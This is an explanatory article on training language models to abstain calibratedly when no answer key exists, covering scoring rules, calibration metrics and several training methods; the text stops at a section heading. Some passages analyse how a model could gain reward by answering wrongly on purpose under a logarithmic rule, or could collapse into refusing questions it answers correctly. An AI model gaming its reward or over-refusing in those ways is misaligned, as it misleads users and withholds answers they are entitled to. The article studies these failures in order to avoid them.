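# Training AI models to abstain when no ground truth exists

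## What calibrated abstention is, and why it normally needs an answer key

Language models will answer almost any question, and some of their answers are wrong. *Abstention* means declining to commit to an answer, for example by replying "I don't know". A model abstains well when it declines the questions it would probably get wrong and answers the rest. Developers can train this skill directly when they have the *ground truth*, a reference answer they can use to grade the model's answer. They reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, and score "I don't know" somewhere in between.

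Many of the questions people most want to ask a capable model have no answer key. Nobody can look up the solution to an open research problem or the result of an election that has not happened. A long legal memo contains right and wrong statements, but a lawyer might need days to sort them. Informed people also disagree on some questions in ways that more facts would not settle. For a model to abstain sensibly on questions like these, there has to be a substitute for the answer key, and what the substitute must provide depends on what the key does when one exists.

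### When answering pays

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives the basic theory, which is the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system should reject whenever the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should reject when *p* is below 1 − *d*.

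The same rule can take the form of a score. Pick a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and an abstention earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ,

so answering pays only when *p* is greater than τ. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.75, the answer earns 0.25 six times in ten and loses 0.75 four times in ten, which averages −0.15. The model should abstain. At τ = 0.5 the same answer would earn +0.10 on average, and the model should give it. The threshold expresses the stakes: low for a pub quiz, high for a drug dose.

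Two numbers describe how a model behaves under such a rule. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of those wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines risk more generally as the average loss over the accepted cases. Neither number means much alone, since a model can make its selective risk very low by answering only the easiest questions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) therefore considers two alternatives to Chow's cost-based model. One maximizes coverage for a fixed limit on risk, and the other minimizes risk for a fixed minimum of coverage.

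### Where *p* comes from

All of this assumes that *p* is known, but in practice the model has only an estimate, and Chow's rule is only as good as that estimate. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 but the model's estimate is 0.9. At τ = 0.75 the model answers, for an estimated average gain of 0.15 per answer, but it actually loses 0.15 on average.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain it with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should equal the share of days on which it rains. The statistician A. P. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other value. For a model, the predicted event is that its answer is right.

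Three measures recur in the literature:

- The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.
- *Expected calibration error* groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's size.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect.

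Expected calibration error, AUROC and Brier score measure different things, and good abstention needs confidence that is both calibrated and able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Take a model that is right on 60% of questions and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. Its expected calibration error is 0, a perfect score, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24. At τ = 0.75 it would abstain on everything, including questions on which it is nearly always right. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model always answers wrongly with 0% confidence and so has no calibration error.

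A developer can measure a model's confidence in at least three ways. *Stated confidence* is a probability, or a phrase such as "fairly sure", that the model writes out. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. *Self-consistency* is how often the model gives answers with the same meaning when asked the same question repeatedly.

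None of the three is *p*. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that stated confidence ran well above accuracy, shifted with the phrasing of the prompt, and only partly followed the probabilities the models gave to their own words. Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy, so the signal was informative but on the wrong scale. A developer with an answer key can correct the scale. For example, if the developer runs the model on a thousand questions with known answers and finds that answers repeated nine times in ten are right 70% of the time, they can then treat nine-in-ten agreement as *p* = 0.7. Developers therefore use the key both to compute the reward in training and to convert a raw signal into a probability. They also need it to compute Brier score, calibration error and AUROC, which all depend on which answers were right.

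### Why models guess even when there is a key

An answer key is not enough if developers use it badly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint largely from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that developers mostly do.

False answers can begin when a model first learns to predict text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern from which to infer them. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after this first stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

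Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but most tests reward guessing. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. However uncertain the model is, some specific answer has a chance of being right, so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In the terms used above, accuracy sets τ to 0. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

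The distortion is easy to see on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The benchmark marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted (Wei and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), but people often quote only the accuracy. In a run that Kalai and colleagues report, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on nearly all the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, but the scoring rule at τ = 0.5 ranks GPT-5-mini higher, with −0.02 per question against −0.28. A model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0. Better models won't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that some real questions are unanswerable at any model size.

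Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses τ/(1 − τ). This is the scoring rule above divided by 1 − τ, so the break-even point is the same: a penalty of 1 corresponds to τ = 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. They state the penalty partly for a practical reason: the right penalty depends on the use, and developers would never agree on a hidden one. Once the threshold is in the prompt, the best policy is to answer when *p* exceeds it, whatever its value. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

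The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 includes a test from that February, in which Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without a stated rule. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

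| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

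The first column illustrates the preprint's complaint, because a safeguard that cuts errors lowers every model's headline score. When the rule is stated, the safeguard helps in every case. The gain in the third column should count for less, though, because the safeguard worked differently there. Mistakes carried no penalty, so abstaining had no benefit and the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

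Stating the penalty also helped without any safeguard. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that, on the questions it chose to answer, the model was right less often than the threshold required. Stating the rule fixed the incentive, but the models still overestimated *p*. These results do not settle whether smaller open models respond to a stated threshold at all. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold.

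### Three ways the truth can be missing

SimpleQA has a reference answer for every question. Take the references away and the difficulty depends on why they are gone.

For open conjectures and future events, the truth exists or will exist, but nobody knows it yet. "Calibrated" still has its ordinary meaning here, that about 70% of the forecasts made at 70% should come true. But checking has to wait, for a few days with a rain forecast and perhaps indefinitely with a conjecture. The questions that are settled early may also differ from those that stay open, and if they do, a good record on the settled questions is weak evidence about the open ones.

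In other cases the truth exists but grading an answer is too hard or too expensive. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions for multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. It requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims, because the replies could not otherwise be graded, and uses an automated judge that searches the web repeatedly for evidence. Such judges also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

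Long answers also require a choice between applying the probability to each claim and applying it to the whole answer. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36%. At τ = 0.75, a calibrated model should state every claim if the claims are judged separately, but abstain if the answer is judged as a whole. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural.

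Finally, there may be no single right answer. Some questions are ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobiles, a case their definition of error does not cover. Other questions depend on values. In both cases, "calibrated" has no meaning until someone chooses the event that *p* is the probability of. That event could be that a given share of some population would endorse the answer, that a particular panel would accept it, or that it is correct on one stated reading of the question. A model can be well calibrated about any of these, but being 70% confident that a panel would accept an answer is different from being 70% confident that the answer is true.

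### Two worlds with the same answers

It is tempting to think that enough cleverness with the model's own outputs could do the key's work. A short argument rules this out.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about findings in some scientific field, and on each question it gives the same answer nearly every time. In one possible world the field's literature is sound and 95 of the answers are right, while in another many of the findings are mistaken and 40 are right. The model was trained on the same papers and produces the same outputs in both worlds, so every *label-free* statistic, one that uses no information about which answers are correct, has the same value in both. This includes agreement, stated confidence, P(True), and the judgments of other models trained on the same papers.

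Any rule built on such statistics must therefore assign the same confidences in both worlds. Calibration requires at least that the average confidence equal the share of right answers, and one average cannot equal both 95% and 40%. The midpoint, 67.5%, is off by 27.5 percentage points in each world. Deciding whether to answer without assigning probabilities doesn't help either. At τ = 0.75, answering all 100 questions earns 20 points in the first world and loses 35 in the second. Abstaining on all of them avoids any loss but provides no answers.

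The 100 answers fit both worlds equally well, so they can't show that the second is unlikely. It may be unlikely, but believing so requires an assumption about how agreement relates to truth. Every method for abstaining without an answer key needs a similar assumption linking its signal to the truth, and the method is calibrated only where that assumption holds.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a closely related result for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Without further assumptions, a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data can be worked out from labelled data of an older kind only when the available information already determines how the new inputs relate to their correct labels. In their example, the mix of inputs has changed in one of two ways. Either certain inputs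 became more common while the link from input to label stayed fixed, or one category became more common while each category's members look as they did before. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases but the classifier's error rate differs, so no method can estimate it correctly in both.

Garg and colleagues still offer a way to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. Their method finds a confidence cut-off on the labelled data such that the share of examples below it equals the known error rate, then applies the same cut-off to the new data. If 35% of the new examples fall below it, the estimated error rate is 35%. Across a range of image and language datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method's assumption held up well in these tests, though it can't be proven from the data at hand, and they acknowledge that the method must fail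 for some kinds of change in the data.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reaches a harsher result, also by reasoning about possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. A detector sees an endless supply of true statements, can query the model without limit, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces falsehoods. For most collections of worlds no detector can succeed, roughly because a run of true statements, however long, may not rule out a world in which something else the model says is false. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds. The setting is idealised (no prompts, no time limit, worst-case worlds), so the result does not predict how often a real detector errs. It does show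 that labelled mistakes can make detection possible, and a question without an answer key cannot provide them.

With added assumptions, it is possible to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers answering the same yes-or-no questions without an answer key. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that one can recover each classifier's accuracy from the predictions alone under standard assumptions of independence. As a simple example, suppose three classifiers have the same accuracy *a* and make their errors independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If each pair agrees 68% of the time, *a* is 0.8 or 0.2, and it must be 0.8 if we also assume that the classifiers beat chance. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy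 from Unlabeled Data*, instead assumed that agreement suggests correctness and that answers breaking a known logical constraint must include an error. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real datasets. The formula in the example fails when classifiers share errors. If all three make the same errors, they agree 100% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 1, whatever their true accuracy is.

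## Training on questions with known answers and transferring the skill

The most direct approach is to train a model to abstain on questions with known answers, such as trivia, exam questions or school mathematics, which are easy to grade, and then rely on the same behaviour for questions that nobody can grade. This assumes that whatever separates right answers from wrong ones on the graded questions also separates them on the others, which is the kind of assumption the two-worlds argument requires. Researchers can check part of this assumption by training on one set of answerable questions and testing on another.

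### Sorting questions into known and unknown

Early methods taught models to abstain by training them on examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) attributed invented facts partly to ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on questions paired with correct answers. If the model didn't learn a fact in its original training, fine-tuning it on the correct answer mostly teaches it to guess.

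In R-Tuning, the developer first asks the model every training question once and compares its answer with the reference. Each training example keeps the correct answer and adds a follow-up question about whether the model is sure. The reply to the follow-up is "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model both the answers and the replies. At test time, the model answers a question and receives the same follow-up, and the developer uses the probability it assigns to being sure in calculating a confidence score.

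Zhang and colleagues used R-Tuning to train models of 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on half the subjects in a dataset, then tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On unseen subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.4, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller models did less well, and R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in two of the six comparisons on unseen subjects. They still concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill", which a model can learn on some tasks and use on others.

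A later test gives reason to doubt that the skill transfers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of R-Tuning on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, using "I don't know" as the correct answer to any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. They then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, whereas the same model without the training solved 83.0%. The training had made the model abstain more, but on the new subject its abstentions no longer had much to do with which problems it could solve.

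### A reward for right, wrong and abstain

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. These scores match the scoring rule with τ = 0.5, apart from a factor of two.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question. It scores each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's own reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If the developer rewards only correctness, an abstention and a wrong answer both get −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With three levels of reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely. When an abstention is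 paired with a right answer, which gets +1, the average is +0.5 and training makes the abstention less likely. A reward of 0 therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model usually gets right.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, given search results to read, answered 19.4% of CRAG questions wrong, down from 43.5%, and 56.6% right, up from 48.8%. Training on correctness alone raised right answers further, to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and got 39.5% wrong.

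Some of the improvement carried over to other question sets. The score, right answers minus wrong ones, rose on all three sets of factual questions that Wei and colleagues had kept out of training. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it rose from −60.5 to −0.9, still slightly below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the model abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

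Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that, at a fixed coverage, a model can lower its selective risk either by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. They compared TruthRL with its own starting model plus an external filter, which withheld an answer when the starting model's repeated answers differed too much in meaning. They adjusted the filter until both systems answered the same share of questions. The starting model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those that the filter declined. The two systems therefore chose about equally well which questions to decline, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from giving more right answers.

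Zhang and colleagues then trained a model for accuracy alone and filtered its answers with a separate confidence estimator. At equal coverage, this system's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. They also report that TruthRL's coverage changed little when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Wei and colleagues had found a larger change on CRAG, where abstention rose from 15.4% to 33.7% as that reward increased from −0.5 to 0.5. It is unclear why the two results differ.

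### Collapse into always abstaining

The same kind of reward can also fail completely. A rational agent would follow Chow's rule, but training only adjusts a model in small steps towards higher reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions those steps lead the model to decline everything.

If a model has a single probability of answering, σ, for all questions, training lowers σ when answering everything would lose points on average. Hard questions cause the drop, but the model also answers fewer easy ones because their probability can't be adjusted separately. Che and colleagues show that with a separate probability for each question, the model would end up close to Chow's rule. The reward the model misses by not answering easy questions could raise σ again, and so could the *KL penalty*, a standard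 safeguard that penalises the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. But both effects contain the factor σ(1 − σ), which falls from 0.25 at σ = 0.5 to about 0.001 at σ = 0.001, so they have almost disappeared by the time the model has almost stopped answering.

A developer watching the training curve could easily mistake this for progress, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which is the score for abstaining.

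Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 models by training them on short factual questions, with easy and hard ones mixed so that answering every question loses points. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model answers well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained once, collapsed just as quickly. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions.

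GRPO also distorts the penalty. When answers become so rare that each group contains at most one, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards cancels out the penalty's size, so only the reward's sign matters. The model then trains as if the penalty were 1, whatever its actual value. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold for answering should be 0.82, but the effective threshold is 0.5, so training encourages guesses that the penalty was meant to prevent.

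Che and colleagues offer two explanations for why TruthRL did not teach its models to refuse every question. They note that its penalty is already 1, so GRPO's distortion changes nothing, and suggest that answering every question may not lose points on its training data. The second explanation is plausible when the model has search results to read, but less so without them. Without search results, the Qwen model that Wei and colleagues trained on correctness alone answered nearly every CRAG test question and got 64.5% wrong, so answering everything did lose points there. Yet the TruthRL version of the same model still answered about a third of the questions. The difference may lie in how the models abstain, since Che and colleagues made theirs choose between answering and refusing with the first word and did not test refusals in free text.

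Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question, each answer gets a confidence score, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. With this method, the smaller model's coverage on the same mix of questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

### Training the confidence instead

A confidence score needs its own reward, because rewarding correctness alone makes the score less accurate. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain that a correctness reward depends only on the total probability the model gives to right answers. It therefore doesn't favour keeping several possibilities open, and the optimum they derive puts all the probability on a single chain of reasoning. A model that has become nearly certain on its training problems tends to be nearly certain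 on new ones too, including those it gets wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, although it solved only about 40% of them.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model writes an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and that 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns −0.01.

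It might seem that the model could do well by giving answers that are certainly wrong and rating them at 0%. Damani and colleagues prove otherwise. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

This is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore scores best by reporting its confidence honestly and choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic rule, another standard way to score probabilities, does not always favor the likeliest answer. Under that rule, an honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A certainly wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would gain by being wrong on purpose.

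The reward of *p*² is almost flat when *p* is near zero. Raising the chance of a correct answer from zero to 10% increases the reward by just 0.01, so the model has little incentive to try on its hardest questions. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term, which removes the flat spot.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with paragraphs to read, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.21, much lower than for the untrained model (0.40) or the one trained on correctness alone (0.46). But with an error of 0.21, answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time, which is below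 a 0.75 threshold. The model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the other datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69).

Ma and colleagues found that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward lowers accuracy. In an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often right, the changes that raise accuracy also raise confidence, while calibration requires confidence to fall. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), splits each reply into reasoning and a confidence statement. It trains the reasoning only on whether the answer was right, and the confidence statement only on its distance from a target. The target blends the result of that one answer with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the problem. Blending helps because a single attempt is either right or wrong, so its result alone is a noisy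 estimate of the probability and pushes confidence towards 0 or 1.

On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. RLCR was nearly as well calibrated, at 0.139, but only 56.5% accurate. The loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues found with RLCR may depend on the task, since Damani and colleagues found hardly any on HotpotQA. DCPO also did well on programming problems, but only after separate training on programming, so these results do not show whether calibration learned on one subject transfers to another.

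### What the trained confidence follows

Good calibration scores do not show what a model has learned to detect. To study this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They tested the models on topics excluded from training. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigns to the correct option. They also measured consistency, which is how much the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single choice.

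On the held-out topics, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured. The first figure uses a number that the model wrote out, and the second uses a *probe*, a simple readout trained on the model's internal activity.

The plots behind the second figure are less encouraging than the figure itself. Each dot is one medical question, with the model's true accuracy on the horizontal axis and its trained confidence on the vertical axis. A good predictor's dots would form a rising diagonal, but those for Qwen3.5-9B form a U. Confidence is high on questions the model reliably gets right, lower where its answers vary between options, and high again on many questions where its accuracy is close to zero.

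If confidence follows consistency, plotting it against accuracy produces this U shape. Suppose the model puts 97% of its probability on option B and 1% on each of three others. Its consistency is 0.88 whatever the right answer is. Its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right, which puts the dot at the far right of the plot, and 0.01 if C is right, which puts the dot at the far left at about the same height. When Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against consistency, the U became a nearly straight line. Confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

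The left arm of the U is therefore made up of *consistent errors*, wrong answers that the model gives almost every time. An abstention rule based on this confidence would still allow many of these answers, even though the model had trained on tens of thousands of graded medical questions.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out category, easy multiplication, was very close to categories in the training set, such as easy addition and medium multiplication. When Yax and colleagues gave the models trained on arithmetic science and medical questions, confidence followed consistency again. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

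Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn two things. Early in training, they learn to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, a signal that exists for any question. Later, they learn how well they tend to do on particular topics, much as an outside observer would, and this knowledge applies only to those topics and closely related ones. Questions without known answers provide no track record to learn from, so only the first signal is available for them. It gives the developer a quick estimate of self-consistency without repeated sampling. This is somewhat useful because agreement often goes with accuracy, but it cannot distinguish answers that are consistently right from answers that are consistently wrong.

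### Ranking and probabilities in a new dataset

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge a model's answers, without changing the model itself. Qwen3-14B gave four answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. The selector trained on these 8,000 graded answers and learned to predict whether an answer is right, given only the question and the answer. Terven and colleagues used another 500 questions to convert the selector's score into a probability, and released an answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold τ. For comparison, they converted the original model's P(True) in the same way and used it to filter answers.

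Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage on new TriviaQA questions rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the selector, and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the selector averaged −0.012 per question, slightly worse than always abstaining. Results differed greatly between the two thresholds. The last column of the table gives the selective risk above which answering scores worse than abstaining.

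| Test set and τ | Filter: coverage, risk | Selector: coverage, risk | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2%, 23.0% | 41%, 16.2% | 35% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1%, 0% | 20.9%, 11.3% | 15% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2%, 63.2% | 14.7%, 45.7% | 35% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2%, 100% | 4.3%, 33.8% | 15% |

On TriviaQA, nearly all the extra coverage comes from the stricter threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. On NQ-Open, the selector is wrong too often at both thresholds.

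The selector's ranking of answers did carry over to NQ-Open, where its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original model's score. The problem was the conversion from score to probability, which came from TriviaQA and gave probabilities that were too high for NQ-Open. At τ = 0.85, every answer the selector released had an estimated chance above 85% of being right, but only about 66% were right. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall, because exact matching against a list of accepted answers rejects some correct ones. After a partial review by hand, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

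Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model with reinforcement learning. Their twelve runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs, and none of the variations they tried gave a consistent gain. One obstacle may be that when every sampled reply to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, changing τ shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and comparing the replies with each other cancels the shift.

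### More abstention without better decisions

The selector and the filter apply the threshold outside the model. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting it in the prompt instead, and the leading models they tested mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models do the same, using 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

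The models reacted mainly to the wording of the prompt, not to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who looked only at the abstention rate could easily conclude that the models were following the threshold.

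Abstention was already at 93% for a threshold of 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions under the same instruction hardly responded to the threshold either. Lacking a good estimate of *p* is not the models' only problem. Moon also stated in the prompt how likely the model's answer was to be right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its abstention on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest threshold and the highest.

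Training helped only partly. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to its recalibrated P(True), with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompt. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence again eliminated abstention. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B went better and beat always abstaining at the unseen threshold of 0.75, so the failure is not universal.

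Moon also tried an external threshold on P(True), and the results depended on the direction of transfer. After calibration on TriviaQA, the method was tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and did worse than always abstaining. After calibration on PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still clearly beat the prompt that names the abstention reply.

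### From answered questions to unanswered ones

This asymmetry is a problem for questions without known answers. When a question has a known answer, it is usually because somebody managed to answer it. A developer who calibrates on such questions and applies the result to open problems is therefore probably moving from easier questions to harder ones, the direction in which transfer works worse. These experiments used only questions with known answers, and their datasets are similar, since TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA all contain short factual questions in English. An open conjecture differs much more from any training set.

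The evidence so far suggests that the ability to rank answers by reliability transfers reasonably well, but the probabilities attached to the ranking do not. The ranking can therefore be used to decide which of a hundred ungraded answers to check first, but not how many of them clear a threshold of 0.75. Errors that a model makes consistently will also appear near the top, because the ranking can't distinguish them from knowledge.

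Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model, in Moon's study, had 32 billion. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well follow a stated threshold better, as the results of Kalai and colleagues suggest. There is less reason to expect larger models to stop making consistent errors. Yax and colleagues point out that training texts contain both true and false statements, and that a model can reproduce both with the same consistency. Grading the model's answers on other topics gives it no way to tell the true statements from the false ones.

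## Agreement among a model's own answers as a sign of knowledge

Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence mostly follows how consistently a model answers. A developer can measure that consistency directly by asking the model the same question many times. This requires no training or answer key, so it is as easy for an open problem as for a trivia question. It is much less clear when this consistency can stand in for *p*, the chance that the answer is right.

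### From repeated answers to a number

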